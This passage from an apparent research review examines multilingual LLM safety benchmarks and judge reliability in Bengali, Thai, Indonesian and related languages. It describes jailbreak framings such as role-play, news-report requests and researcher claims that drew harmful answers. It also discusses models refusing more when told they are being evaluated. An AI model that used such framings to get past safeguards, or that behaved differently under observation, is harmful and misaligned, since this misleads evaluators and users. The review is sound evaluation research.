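The local terms come from a "cultural card" for each language, a list of groups, organisations, events and institutions with notes on how to use them. One model wrote the cards and another checked them. The researchers reviewed by hand only the cards for the few languages they used to develop the method. A judge then rejected any term that didn't suit the sentence, and only 27% of the HarmBench templates took a local term.

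Safety experts who were native or fluent speakers rated MSafeTemp prompts in 11 languages at 4.43 out of 5 for naturalness and 4.46 for cultural fit, though most languages had only one or two raters. They agreed with 91% of the "harmful" labels but only 65% of the "harmless" ones, so some refusals scored as mistakes may be reasonable.

### Local terms that lowered the rate

Local versions of the HarmBench prompts clearly lowered the average unsafe-response rate for five of seven leading open-weight models. Local versions of the WildGuardMix prompts lowered it for six of the seven. The largest drop was from 13.1% to 5.9%, for Apertus-70B, a Swiss model well above this report's size limit. The rate for the smaller Apertus-8B rose on HarmBench, from 10.1% to 12.4%. Results for other small models were mixed, with Llama-3.1-8B falling from 15.8% to 13.1% and Olmo-3-7B rising from 21.9% to 27.3%.

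These averages may not cover the same templates. Neuwinger and colleagues say they do, but the rates for translated prompts are almost identical to those for the entire translated set, so the translated averages seem to include the many templates that had no local version. If those templates were easier or harder to refuse than the rest, the comparison would be skewed.

A smaller test avoids this problem. In twelve languages, the researchers compared versions of the same requests and also made a set in which only the local term changed and the rest of the wording stayed fixed, apart from grammar:

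| Version of the prompt | Apertus-8B | Olmo-3.1-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Generic term | 11.2% | 14.0% |
| Local term, wording fixed | 13.1% | 13.3% |
| Local term, wording free to change | 13.9% | 14.4% |

Neither using a local term nor rephrasing the request around it made much difference to how often these models failed. All the differences were under three points.

Using local terms did change which requests the models failed on. Of the requests that a model answered unsafely with at least one kind of term, it answered fewer than half unsafely with both. About 45% of the failures that occurred with only one kind occurred with local terms. Neuwinger and colleagues conclude that local prompts reveal failures that translated prompts miss.

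That is true of the translated prompts the researchers tested, but it doesn't show that the failures depend on local culture. A second batch of generic terms would have been a useful control. Two generic batches would also each have exposed some failures that the other missed, and if they were equally effective, about half of those failures would have come from each. The researchers' own results show how much a change of term can matter, since testing one generic term per WildGuardMix template missed roughly half of the templates that could produce an unsafe answer.

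### Why the two studies disagree

Adaptation raised the rate in one study and usually lowered it in the other. The choice of models can't fully explain this difference, because both studies tested Llama-3.1-8B. Its rate rose in all four of Choi and colleagues' languages, by an average of 6.7 points, but fell by an average of 2.75 points across MSafeTemp's 58 languages with local versions. The choice of languages may explain some of the difference, since Llama's rate rose in 13 of the 58, and Thai or Khmer could be among those 13.

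Prompt construction seems a likelier explanation. MSafeTemp usually replaces a phrase and keeps the rest of the request, whereas Choi and colleagues' method can build a new scenario from local news, laws and online disputes. A model may have learned to refuse insults about an ethnic group, whatever the group's name, without learning why a particular rumour is dangerous in Thailand. In MSafeTemp's fixed-wording test, neither the local term nor the light rephrasing had much effect, which supports this reading.

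The original English prompts also differ. Choi and colleagues' prompts cover categories including discrimination, sexual content and misinformation, where local detail can change what a request means. More than half of MSafeTemp's HarmBench prompts concern harm and misuse, including malicious code and chemical or biological misuse, where a local name may add little. The studies also used different judges. Llama-3.1-8B's rate on translated prompts was between 38% and 60% in one study and about 16% in the other, so the studies were not measuring the same thing even before adaptation.

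### Separating language from setting

An adapted Korean prompt differs from its English original in both language and setting. In *ROK-FORTRESS*, Lee, Maurya and colleagues (2026) separated the two by writing four versions of each of 670 prompts, with an American and a Korean setting in each language. For example, the American test site Groom Lake became the Anheung Test Site. Native Korean speakers translated and adapted the prompts without AI tools. Another 565 prompts had no national setting, so they have only an English and a Korean version.

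The prompts concern serious threats such as weapons, political violence and organised crime. Each comes with up to seven yes-or-no questions about harmful content in the model's answer. A refusal scores 0, and any other answer scores up to 100 depending on how many of these harms it contains and how severe they are.

Suppose a model has these scores:

| | American setting | Korean setting |
|---|---|---|
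| English | 40 | 36 |
| Korean | 28 | 26 |

A tester with only the English original and the fully adapted Korean version would see a 14-point drop but couldn't tell what caused it. The other two versions show that changing the language accounts for 10 to 12 points and changing the setting for 2 to 4.

The real averages over 14 models were similar. Switching to Korean lowered the score by about 10 points, and switching to a Korean setting lowered it by about 4. Models refused about 7 percentage points more often in Korean, and some refused up to twice as many harmless prompts, so part of the apparent safety was general caution. But when Lee and colleagues left out refusals, 12 of the 14 models still gave significantly less harmful answers in Korean.

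The way the prompts were developed probably explains much of this. Red-teamers had refined them against American models, using role-play, disguised wording and other tricks to get past refusals. Tricks tuned to work in English may work less well in translation. Lee and colleagues tested this by reducing each prompt to a direct request of one or two sentences. The average effect of language almost disappeared, and the five general-purpose open-weight models, all much larger than 10 billion parameters, now complied 6.0 points more often in Korean than in English. The closed models still complied 4.5 points less often in Korean.

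Direct requests are closer to what most people would type, so the reversed result is more relevant to an ordinary Korean service. It may not hold for small models or for Bengali, which has much less digital text than Korean.

ROK-FORTRESS and MSafeTemp both kept the original request but replaced its local references, and found that this had little effect or made models look safer. Choi and colleagues' method, which adds new local content, made models look less safe. The studies differ in too many other ways to support a firm conclusion, but together they suggest that unfamiliar local situations are a bigger problem than unfamiliar local names.

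### What each method can measure

Translated prompts are best for isolating the effect of language. If a model refuses a request in English but complies with an accurate Bengali translation, the switch to Bengali caused the change, since the request is otherwise the same. The result holds only for that style of request, as the Korean experiment shows. It is also a poor estimate of how the model handles problems specific to Bangladesh, which the English set may not include.

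A tester can check whether a model recognises a local term by changing only that term. Full adaptation changes too much at once to isolate the term's effect, but it is good at finding weak spots. In Choi and colleagues' study, adapting prompts about false information raised the Thai rate by 20.3 points. A tester can start looking for failures there without knowing exactly what caused the increase.

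Natively written prompts can cover harms that no English test includes. But a high rate of unsafe responses to them doesn't show that a model is less safe in the local language than in English, because it might fail on the same questions in English. Testing the model on English translations of the prompts as well would show whether it does.

To estimate how often their own patients would receive an unsafe answer, the clinics in Jakarta would need a sample of those patients' questions, collected with consent, including the harmless ones that the model should answer.

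## How answers are judged, and when failure to understand looks like safety

After a model answers the test prompts, someone has to decide which answers are unsafe. Suppose a model answers a Bengali question about selling *yaba* by warning about the law, then describing how dealers avoid the police. One labeller might call the answer safe because of the warning, and another might call it unsafe because of the description. Other answers are harmless only because the model didn't understand the question, and many tests count those as safe.

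### People, model judges and guard models

Native speakers are usually the best judges of whether an answer would do harm in their own country, but their time is expensive. In *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (Anyanwu, Lemofouet and colleagues, 2026), two native speakers of each language labelled answers in English, Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin, and a third person settled disagreements. The paper bases its results on 2,160 answers, 30% of those collected.

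Model judges can label far more answers than human judges can. For *IndicSafe* (2026), GPT-4o labelled about 60,000 answers in 12 South Asian languages. A model judge normally receives the prompt, the answer and a set of written rules. Its own safety training can interfere with labelling, as it can with translation. In trials for *AfriGuard* (2026), a dataset in ten African languages, up to 70% of attempts to judge material with unsafe native-language prompts failed or hit a safety block. If a tester drops the answers that the judge won't label, the remaining answers may be milder than the full set.

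Testers can also use a guard model as a judge by giving it a prompt with an answer and recording the label it returns. Neuwinger and colleagues used GPT-OSS-Safeguard-120B this way across many languages. One drawback is that a guard model may come with its own definition of unsafe. Meta's Llama Guard 4, for example, uses a list of hazards from the industry group MLCommons.

Judges disagree about that definition even in English. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026), Anthropic's Haiku model rated most answers in one category unsafe, and its output gave the reason that language models shouldn't give such advice in regulated fields. The other judges were more lenient. Judgments also depend on how the instructions are worded. *PRIMEAPE* (2026) compared judges under three versions of their instructions, in languages including Hindi and Urdu.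 On safety, the same judge came first under all three versions in only 29% of cases, although the strongest judges' average scores across all criteria barely changed.

A tester who doubts a judge's Bengali can translate the answers into English first, as Deng and colleagues did for MultiJail, but translation may hide how garbled an answer was. Judging in the original language does not necessarily distort the results. *Who Pays More for Safety?* (2026) had a model choose the better of two answers in the original language and again in English translation. For Korean, one side's share of wins moved only from 56.0% to 57.1%. This is indirect evidence, because choosing between two answers is a different task from labelling one unsafe. *Scaling Multilingual Safety and Reasoning Evaluation through Reasoning-Guided Translation* (2026) leaves the answer in its original language but gives the judge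 the English original of the prompt, so that at least the user's request is clear.

### Measuring agreement

To check a judge, testers ask people to label a sample of the same answers. The percentage of matching labels can be misleading when most answers are safe. Suppose two people label 100 answers and each calls 10 unsafe, but they agree on only 4 of those. Both call 84 answers safe, so they agree on 88% of the answers but disagree on 12 of the 16 that at least one of them called unsafe.

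Cohen's kappa (κ) corrects for agreement that would occur by chance:

κ = (Po − Pe) ÷ (1 − Pe)

Po is the observed share of matching labels. Pe is the share expected by chance, given how often each person uses each label. In the example, Pe is (0.10 × 0.10) + (0.90 × 0.90) = 0.82, so κ is (0.88 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82), or 0.33.

When bilingual reviewers checked 5% of GPT-4o's labels for *IndicSafe*, kappa was about 0.64. Researchers call a kappa above 0.60 "substantial" agreement, following a convention from 1977, but this rule of thumb doesn't show whether the labels are good enough for a particular decision.

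Some studies compare only the total number of answers that human reviewers and an AI judge call unsafe. In *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026), human reviewers called 136 of 300 answers unsafe and GPT-4o called 150 unsafe. Those totals are close, but the reviewers and GPT-4o may have flagged different answers.

### The BanglaSafe audit

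Islam and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.7 as the main judge for BanglaSafe. Claude sorted answers into four classes: refusals, answers that discuss only law or policy, partial help (such as naming criminals' tactics) and harmful help (such as prices or step-by-step instructions). The headline unsafe-response rate of 53.6% includes both partial and harmful help. Counting only harmful help lowers it to 14.7%.

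Two native speakers labelled 300 of the answers without seeing Claude's labels, and two guard models labelled answers from the full set. Agreement on whether an answer was safe or unsafe was as follows:

| Labellers compared | κ |
|---|---|
| The two native speakers | 0.586 |
| Main judge and first speaker | 0.666 |
| Main judge and second speaker | 0.557 |
| Main judge and GPT-OSS-Safeguard | 0.667 |
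| Main judge and Llama Guard 4 | 0.014 |

Claude agreed with the speakers about as well as they agreed with each other, which is a modest standard because they often disagreed. The speakers' kappa was only 0.286 when they used all four classes, so the line between partial and harmful help is especially uncertain.

Claude had also drafted 570 of the 879 prompts, which is a good reason to try a different judge. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro relabelled all 15,822 answers. Its labels agreed with Claude's with a kappa of 0.787, and it ranked the 18 tested models in almost the same order. By contrast, *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (2026) ranked 13 models under different benchmarks and scoring methods, and those in the middle often changed places.

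Two models can also agree because they make the same mistake. Garg, Mitra and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English*, used one model to label refusals and a second to check its labels. In Telugu, the two models agreed closely (kappa 0.88), but the first model agreed less with a native speaker (kappa 0.56). In all 68 disagreements with the speaker, the first model labelled a response a refusal and the speaker judged it compliant. Four prompts accounted for 46 of these disagreements, so the error may not be widespread, but checking against the second model did not reveal it.

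Llama Guard's agreement with Claude was barely better than chance (kappa 0.014). Islam and colleagues attribute this to different thresholds for labelling an answer unsafe. Llama Guard labelled 15.4% of answers unsafe, close to the share that Claude classed as harmful help, but Claude's unsafe label also covered partial help.

If the guard and Claude differed only in their thresholds, Claude would also flag every answer that the guard flagged as unsafe. Using the published rates, the table compares the overlap this would produce in 1,000 answers with the overlap that a kappa of 0.014 implies.

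| | Only thresholds differ | κ = 0.014 |
|---|---|---|
| Both call it unsafe | 154 | 86 |
| Only Claude calls it unsafe | 382 | 450 |
| Only the guard calls it unsafe | 0 | 68 |
| Both call it safe | 464 | 396 |

In the first column, the labels match for 618 answers, so Po is 0.618. Chance agreement is (0.536 × 0.154) + (0.464 × 0.846) = 0.475. That gives a kappa of 0.143 ÷ 0.525, or 0.27, which is far above 0.014. Different thresholds therefore can't be the whole explanation. In the second column, Claude agrees with about 56% of the guard's unsafe labels. Since Claude called 54% of all answers unsafe, knowing the guard's label barely helps predict Claude's.

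The calculation uses Claude's rate for all the answers, while the published kappa covers only the 12,279 that both models labelled. Islam and colleagues do not give Claude's rate for that subset. Thresholds alone could produce a kappa of 0.014 only if that rate were about 96%, which is unlikely.

Poor Bengali doesn't fully explain the disagreement either. Llama Guard 4 flagged 22.4% of answers to formal Bengali prompts as unsafe, but only 3.3% of answers to English prompts in which the user claimed to be a researcher. Claude rated more than half of the answers in each group unsafe. The audit didn't compare Llama Guard with the native speakers directly, but Claude's ratings agreed reasonably well with theirs and hardly at all with the guard's. Testers therefore shouldn't use Llama Guard 4 alone to score answers like these.

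### Human checks in ten languages

In a joint exercise, several governments' AI safety bodies compared a model judge with human reviewers in ten languages. *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports the results for two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B, both above this report's size limit. The judge and the reviewers disagreed on more than 5% of labels in six languages: Japanese (18.9%), Telugu (15.0%), Mandarin (10.6%), Farsi (8.9%), French (8.3%) and Korean (6.7%).

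These errors are large compared with the rates the exercise was measuring. On average across languages, the reviewers found about 15% of one model's answers unacceptable and 26% of the other's. A judge that mislabels 15% of answers, mostly in the same direction, could roughly double the first model's measured rate or bring it close to zero.

Disagreement between the judge and reviewers was highest in Japanese and no more than 5% in Swahili and Malay, so it did not simply rise as languages became less well resourced. Some of the variation may come from the reviewers, since different people handled different languages and most languages had few reviewers. The prompts also varied between languages. In the non-English languages, disagreement was highest on jailbreaks (prompts that use tricks to get round a model's safety training), which the Cantonese test didn't include.

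The most common cause of disagreement was an answer that opened with a warning and then helped anyway. In one example, a user who had a lock of a named man's hair asked whether it would work for a DNA test. The model mentioned legal and ethical concerns but also explained what condition the hair had to be in. The judge accepted the answer because it contained a warning, but the human reviewer rejected it because it helped. Mistakes like this make a model look safer than it is. To prevent them, BanglaSafe's rules require the judge to ignore an opening refusal and label what follows.

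The correct label can also depend on local law. The Cantonese reviewers, who applied Canadian law, found that one prompt meant to test for copyright violations concerned T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, which is out of copyright in Canada.

Vij and colleagues conclude that a model judge is a useful baseline but still needs human oversight. They suggest having software pick out borderline answers for people to review. They also recommend more labels for answers that are off-topic or gibberish, which fit poorly into either "acceptable" or "unacceptable".

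### Harmless because the model did not understand

A model that could barely write Hausa, a West African language, got a perfect safety score in it. In *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages*, Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen2.5-7B 500 harmful Hausa prompts before training it on any Hausa safety data. Its refusal rate was 100%, but Gemini, the judge, rated 96.2% of these "refusals" as low quality and 0.4% as high quality. When asked how to steal candles from a shop, the model rambled about the shop, and when asked what *dahu*, a millet dish, was, it replied in Chinese.

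The scoring rules explain the perfect result. Gemini could label an answer only as safe or unsafe, and the researchers counted every safe answer as a refusal, even if the model had not declined anything. The 100% therefore means only that Gemini found no harmful help in the answers. Four versions of the model that the researchers later trained also scored 100%. One of them declined to help steal the candles and then suggested ways around the problem. No native speakers checked the labels, so Gemini may have missed other harmful answers in Hausa.

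Gemini's quality ratings do not measure understanding either. One trained version replied, in fluent Hausa, that *dahu* was an organisation that looks after animals. Gemini rated that answer high-quality and helpful.

*Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* found similar failures in four small models, with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Refusals made up 70.1% of their non-harmful answers in English but between 23.3% and 60.8% in six other languages, where failed answers were more common. The models' average harm score was also lower in the four lower-resource languages than in English (52.7% against 64.3%), which an ordinary evaluation would report as better safety. For the larger models in the study, refusals remained the most common kind of non-harmful answer in every language.

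Cohere Labs Community's *Mix, Fine-Tune, Break* describes models that answered in the wrong language or translated the prompt instead of responding to it. These failures are easy to spot, but a fluent answer to a different question is harder to catch.

### What a comprehension check adds

Anyanwu and colleagues asked their native speakers to label understanding separately from harm. The prompts were the same 400 harmful requests in each language. Results for one small open-weight model and one closed model were:

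| Model | Language | Refused | Harmful answer | Understood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | English | 21% | 34% | 82% |
| | Nigerian Pidgin | 8% | 46% | 50% |
| | Yoruba | 0% | 11% | 8% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | English | 69% | 13% | 98% |
| | Nigerian Pidgin | 67% | 12% | 98% |
| | Yoruba | 55% | 6% | 92% |

Both models gave fewer harmful answers in Yoruba than in English. Gemini understood most of the Yoruba prompts and refused more than half, so its low rate probably reflects real safety. Llama refused none, understood very few, and sometimes just repeated the prompt over and over. In Pidgin, which shares much of its vocabulary with English, Llama understood half the prompts and gave more harmful answers than in English. A model that understands a language moderately well can therefore be more dangerous than one that hardly understands it.

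The speakers could not always tell from an answer whether the model had understood the prompt. They judged that GPT-4o mini understood 50% of the English prompts but 72% of the Yoruba ones. It refused 47% of the English prompts, and a short refusal may not show whether the model understood. They also labelled more of Llama's Yoruba answers harmful (11%) than understood (8%), so an answer can be harmful without showing that the model understood the request. Testing understanding separately, for example by having the model summarise each request or answer harmless questions that use the same vocabulary, avoids some of these problems.

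Suppose a model answers 8 of 100 harmful Bengali prompts unsafely. It understood only 20 of the prompts, and all 8 unsafe answers came from those. Its unsafe-response rate is 8% overall and 40% among the prompts it understood. The 8% rate describes what users would get from the model today. The 40% rate better indicates the risk if someone trains the model on more Bengali text, because the model might learn to understand the other 80 prompts without learning to refuse them.

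This problem may be smaller in Bengali and Thai than in Hausa or Yoruba. *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* reports results for Llama-3-8B on MultiJail's 315 prompts per language. GPT-4o classed 8 of its Bengali answers and 4 of its Thai answers as invalid, compared with 94 in Swahili. A second judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, classed 3 as invalid in Bengali, none in Thai and 71 in Swahili. But an "invalid" label identifies nonsense more reliably than misunderstandings. *AfriGuard* uses separate labels for safe handling and language quality, so a tester can tell a clear refusal from a garbled one.

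### When a model is told about the test

Even perfectly labelled answers may not predict how a model will behave in use. Garg and colleagues placed different notes before the same prompts in English and five Indian languages, including Bengali. In the plainest note, they told the model only that it was a helpful assistant. In another, they added that this was a formal safety evaluation and that unsafe responses would count as failures. They tested four open-weight models with 24 to 72 billion parameters, all above this report's size limit.

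Compared with the plain note, the evaluation note raised refusals of harmful prompts by 14.4 percentage points in the Indian languages and 10.6 points in English. In Bengali, the models' average refusal rate for these prompts rose from 76% to 92%. The note also raised the refusal rate for harmless prompts in the Indian languages, from 6.9% to 11.3%.

Garg and colleagues describe this as evaluation awareness, meaning that a model can tell when it is being tested and may behave differently as a result. A simpler explanation is that the model follows the note without recognising a test, because telling it that unsafe responses count as failures is close to instructing it to refuse harmful requests. Another comparison, with a weaker hint, used two notes saying that the model's responses were being logged, one for product improvement and the other for review by a safety team. Refusals were 4.6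 points higher with the safety-team note, but that note also mentioned compliance with usage policies, so the comparison doesn't rule out the simpler explanation.

Most benchmark prompts don't mention that they are part of a test, and the study did not examine whether models recognise unannounced tests in Bengali. This evidence does not justify subtracting 14 points from published refusal rates, especially for small models, which the study did not include. The study does show that the text around a prompt can change the result considerably, so the clinics in Jakarta should test their model with the exact instructions it will have in the live service and leave out any mention of an evaluation.

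## What tests found in Bengali, Thai and Indonesian

In BanglaSafe, a test of 18 models, the writing style of a Bengali request affected how often models gave harmful answers more than the switch from English to Bengali did. The models gave at least partly harmful answers to 50.4% of harmful requests in direct English, 63.3% in newspaper-style Bengali and 45.8% in text-message Bengali. Results in Thai and Indonesian also depend heavily on what the testers asked, and in each language some small models did far better than others of about the same size.

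### Five versions of a Bengali request

Islam and colleagues built BanglaSafe around 17 kinds of harm in Bangladesh, including dowry violence, child marriage, acid attacks, mobile payment fraud, food adulteration and self-harm. They included an act only if Bangladeshi law forbids it or people across the country's social, political and religious divides would agree it is harmful. This rule excluded disputed subjects such as blasphemy and sex work.

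The 879 prompts present these harms in five versions. The researchers sent them to the models at temperature zero with no system prompt. "Partly harmful" answers are those the judge labelled as partial help.

| Version | Prompts | Partly or fully harmful | Fully harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct English | 173 | 50.4% | 18.7% |
| English, from a self-described researcher | 165 | 53.4% | 20.8% |
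| Newspaper Bengali | 174 | 63.3% | 13.5% |
| Colloquial Bengali mixed with English | 190 | 45.8% | 7.7% |
| Official Bengali, from a named institution | 177 | 55.7% | 14.0% |

The models gave fewer fully harmful answers to all three Bengali versions than to either English version. The increase in newspaper Bengali comes entirely from partly harmful answers, which made up about 50% of the total, compared with 32% in direct English. Whether the models look less safe in Bengali therefore depends on how much weight a tester gives to partly harmful answers, and even native speakers often disagreed about that category.

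The unsafe-response rate was lower for the 309 prompts that a native speaker wrote (47.6%) than for the 570 that Claude drafted (56.9%).

Self-harm had the lowest unsafe-response rate of the 17 categories (40.9%) but the highest rate of fully harmful answers (25.9%). A deployer that looked only at the unsafe-response rate could miss the most serious failures.

### Why newspaper style raised the rate

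One of the researchers read 200 partly or fully harmful answers to the newspaper-style prompts. All but six were written as news articles, with features such as bylines, section headings and quotations from named experts. The harmful information appeared in the body of the article, often in a section on how the crime worked. Islam and colleagues conclude that the models treated the request as a reporting task.

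The sample came from the models and categories with the highest rates, and it contained no refusals. It is good evidence of what the failures looked like, but weaker evidence that the newspaper style caused them.

A more basic problem with the comparison of styles is that the prompts also differ in their stated purpose. The newspaper prompts are requests for a report, while the colloquial ones are requests to a friend for help or descriptions of a personal emergency. The 17-point gap between them therefore combines the effect of formal Bengali with the effect of a different purpose. The 13-point gap between direct English and newspaper Bengali has the same problem, because BanglaSafe has no newspaper-style prompts in English.

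The models also differed widely around that 13-point average. Google's Gemma-4-26B went from 18.5% in direct English to 90.8% in newspaper Bengali, and its Gemini-2.5-Flash went from 14.5% to 87.9%. Without these two, the average increase is about 5 points. Six of the 18 models had lower rates in newspaper Bengali than in English.

The newspaper framing can't be the main explanation for the two Google models' rates, which were also about 70% in colloquial Bengali. Much of their caution in English seems not to carry over to Bengali. For most of the other models, the style of the Bengali prompt mattered more than the change of language.

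Claiming to be a researcher raised the average rate in English by only about 3 points. Naming a real incident barely changed the average, but it raised the rate by 29 points for communal violence and lowered it by 16 for acid attacks and other burns.

### Small models in BanglaSafe

Five of the models have fewer than 10 billion parameters. The two TigerLLM models are regional models for Bengali. The first three columns of figures count partly and fully harmful answers.

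| Model | Direct English | Newspaper Bengali | Colloquial Bengali | Fully harmful, all versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 87.9% | 77.0% | 51.6% | 21.6% |
| TigerLLM-9B | 89.6% | 79.9% | 65.8% | 10.8% |
| TigerLLM-1B | 22.5% | 4.6% | 4.7% | 1.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.1% | 18.4% | 3.7% | 0.3% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 2.3% | 10.3% | 1.6% | 0.5% |

The overall pattern doesn't hold for this group. Its average rate of unsafe answers fell from 43% in direct English to 38% in newspaper Bengali and 25% in colloquial Bengali. Only the two Llama models did worse in newspaper Bengali than in English. Llama-3.1-8B gave 32 unsafe answers out of 174 in newspaper Bengali and 21 out of 173 in English, a difference that could be chance. In colloquial Bengali it gave 7 out of 190, and the drop from newspaper Bengali is too large to be chance.

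Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B are the same size, but their rates across all five versions were 78.5% and 8.4%. When the user claimed to be a researcher writing in English, Qwen's rate reached 98.2%.

The judge labelled 81.6% of Llama's answers as refusals, so its low rate doesn't seem to come from failing to understand the prompts. But BanglaSafe has no harmless prompts, so it can't show whether Llama also refuses legitimate questions about the same crimes.

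The figures for TigerLLM-1B are weaker evidence about safety. Islam and colleagues describe the model as working near the limit of its abilities, and none of their four labels covers answers that make no sense, so some of its apparent refusals may be garbled text.

### How little a few prompts can prove

Gaikwad (2026), in *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation*, tested Llama-3.1-8B on 100 HarmBench prompts in English and in machine translations into Bengali and four other languages. The test took about two hours on a consumer computer. A small guard model, Llama-Guard-3-1B, labelled the answers.

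Gaikwad then dropped the 25 prompts about copyright. The model reproduced English song lyrics but couldn't write fluent Yoruba ones, so those prompts measured its ability rather than its safety. On the other 75 prompts, it gave eight unsafe answers in Bengali and none in English.

Each range below is a 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of true rates compatible with the result. "Contextual" prompts include background text. The last row gives the interval for the combined counts, calculated the same way.

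| Prompts | Unsafe in English | Unsafe in Bengali |
|---|---|---|
| Standard (50) | 0 (0% to 7.1%) | 4 (3.2% to 18.8%) |
| Contextual (25) | 0 (0% to 13.3%) | 4 (6.4% to 34.7%) |
| Both (75) | 0 (0% to 4.9%) | 8 (5.5% to 19.7%) |

The 16% rate for contextual prompts in Bengali comes from four answers out of 25, and the true rate could be anywhere from 6% to 35%. Neither of the first two rows is strong evidence that Llama's safety differs between the languages. If it were equally safe in both, a difference of four to zero would still appear in roughly one test in nine.

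The combined result is stronger, since chance would produce an eight-to-zero difference in fewer than one test in a hundred. But no Bengali speaker checked the labels, and if three of the eight were wrong, the difference would no longer be statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

Across Bengali and the other four languages, 35 of 375 answers were unsafe, compared with none of 75 in English. This makes some gap between English and the other languages more likely, but adds no evidence about Bengali in particular.

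Gaikwad calls the test an existence proof, which is fair, but also says readers should treat the rates as a lower bound because machine translation misses local detail. That doesn't follow, because local detail lowered this model's average rate in MSafeTemp, and translation errors can raise or lower the rates.

The test is most useful as a method that deployers can repeat with more prompts. If the true rate is about 10%, estimating it to within 3 percentage points takes roughly 400 prompts.

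### Thai

*ThaiSafetyBench* covers 17 types of harm with 1,954 prompts. Most of the types come from Do-Not-Answer and would apply in any country. They fall into five areas: discrimination and toxic language, unhealthy reliance on chatbots, leaks of private or sensitive information, malicious uses, and misinformation.

A sixth area, Thai socio-cultural harm, covers border issues, damage to cultural heritage, COVID-19, the monarchy and breaches of etiquette. The researchers based the etiquette prompts on a government guide to Thai manners. For one type of misinformation, they turned false stories recorded by Thailand's Anti-Fake News Center into requests. Altogether, 51.9% of the prompts have a specifically Thai context.

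The researchers tested 24 models, 13 of them with 8 billion parameters or fewer. They averaged the labels of two judges, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gemini labeled fewer answers unsafe than GPT-4.1 did for every model, but the two judges ranked the models in almost the same order.

Closed models such as Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 did well, and most of the open-weight models gave unsafe responses more often. But SeaLLMs-v3-7B, a small open-weight model for Southeast Asia, came close to the closed models. On average, the models were safest on prompts about private and sensitive information and relatively weak on prompts about Thai socio-cultural harm.

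Prompts with a Thai context also consistently drew unsafe responses more often than general prompts did. *ThaiSafetyBench* presents this as evidence that models need safety training suited to Thai culture, but the two groups of prompts differ in more than culture. The general prompts are translations of a public English dataset that some developers may have used in training, while the Thai ones cover different harms and come from different sources.

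The models may also fail on these prompts for different reasons. A model can repeat a Thai rumour because it lacks the information to identify it as false, and training it to refuse more requests wouldn't fix that. Choi and colleagues' paired test is better evidence that local content matters.

The public version of the dataset contains 1,889 prompts. The researchers withheld the other 65, the whole monarchy category, to comply with Thai regulations. Leaving out this 3% of the set barely affects a model's average score. But insulting the monarchy is a crime in Thailand, so a company using the public version can't test its model on a subject where a bad answer could bring legal trouble.

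The category also shows how much a safety score depends on who defines harm. It covers content that could offend the monarchy or weaken reverence for it, including some that people in other countries would consider ordinary political criticism. BanglaSafe's rule for choosing harms was meant to exclude such disputes over what counts as harmful.

Like BanglaSafe, *ThaiSafetyBench* has no harmless prompts, a limitation that the researchers acknowledge.

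### Indonesian and three regional languages

IndoSafety is the only one of the three national benchmarks that compares the same requests across related languages. Azmi and colleagues produced versions of 500 formal Indonesian prompts in colloquial Indonesian, Javanese, Sundanese and Minangkabau. Native speakers corrected every version. GPT-4o judged the answers, including its own, using a list of yes-or-no questions for each kind of harm.

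The table gives unsafe-response rates in percent. A dash means the researchers skipped that language because the model doesn't support it. The first seven models are small.

| Model | Formal | Colloquial | Javanese | Sundanese | Minangkabau |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 4.4 | 4.8 | – | – | – |
| SeaLLMs-v3-7B | 7.2 | 9.2 | 14.0 | – | – |
| SEA-LION v3 | 11.0 | 14.0 | 25.0 | 25.8 | – |
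| SahabatAI-9B | 13.6 | 19.8 | 26.6 | 34.8 | – |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 15.0 | 18.2 | – | – | – |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 19.8 | 19.8 | – | – | – |
| Sailor2-8B | 40.2 | 32.8 | 39.2 | 35.6 | – |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 11.4 | 13.2 | – | – | – |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 7.2 | 9.4 | 12.0 | 13.6 | 9.6 |
| GPT-4o | 9.2 | 10.0 | 11.0 | 11.6 | 19.2 |

In formal Indonesian, the small models' rates ranged from 4.4% to 40.2%. Gemma-2-9B had a lower rate than either closed model, though the closed models tested were 2024 versions.

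Eight of the ten models did slightly worse in colloquial Indonesian than in formal Indonesian, the opposite of the result in Bengali. Most of these differences were about 3 points or less, too small to mean much for any one model. IndoSafety is a cleaner test of formality than BanglaSafe because GPT-4o reworded each formal prompt without giving the request a new purpose. Its results suggest that BanglaSafe's large gap came more from asking for a news report than from using formal language, although the two languages may also differ.

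The regional languages made a bigger difference. SEA-LION's rate of unsafe answers more than doubled between formal Indonesian and Javanese. The rate for SahabatAI, a regional model made for Indonesia, rose from 13.6% in formal Indonesian to 34.8% in Sundanese. Of its 174 unsafe answers in Sundanese, 121 were to requests it had handled safely in formal Indonesian, so a company that tested it only in the national language would have missed them. GPT-4o did only slightly worse in Javanese and Sundanese, but its rate doubled in Minangkabau.

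The dashes mark missing results. IndoSafety doesn't show how safely Gemma or Llama would respond in Javanese, but people can type Javanese into services built on those models.

A model's average can also hide which requests it fails on. The table below shows the number of unsafe answers out of total prompts for three models in formal Indonesian.

| Area | SeaLLMs-v3-7B | SEA-LION v3 | Sailor2-8B |
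|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious uses | 2 of 125 (2%) | 6 of 125 (5%) | 39 of 125 (31%) |
| Misinformation | 12 of 54 (22%) | 20 of 54 (37%) | 33 of 54 (61%) |
| Reliance on chatbots and mental health | 6 of 38 (16%) | 9 of 38 (24%) | 20 of 38 (53%) |
| Indonesian sensitivities | 13 of 123 (11%) | 19 of 123 (15%) | 57 of 123 (46%) |

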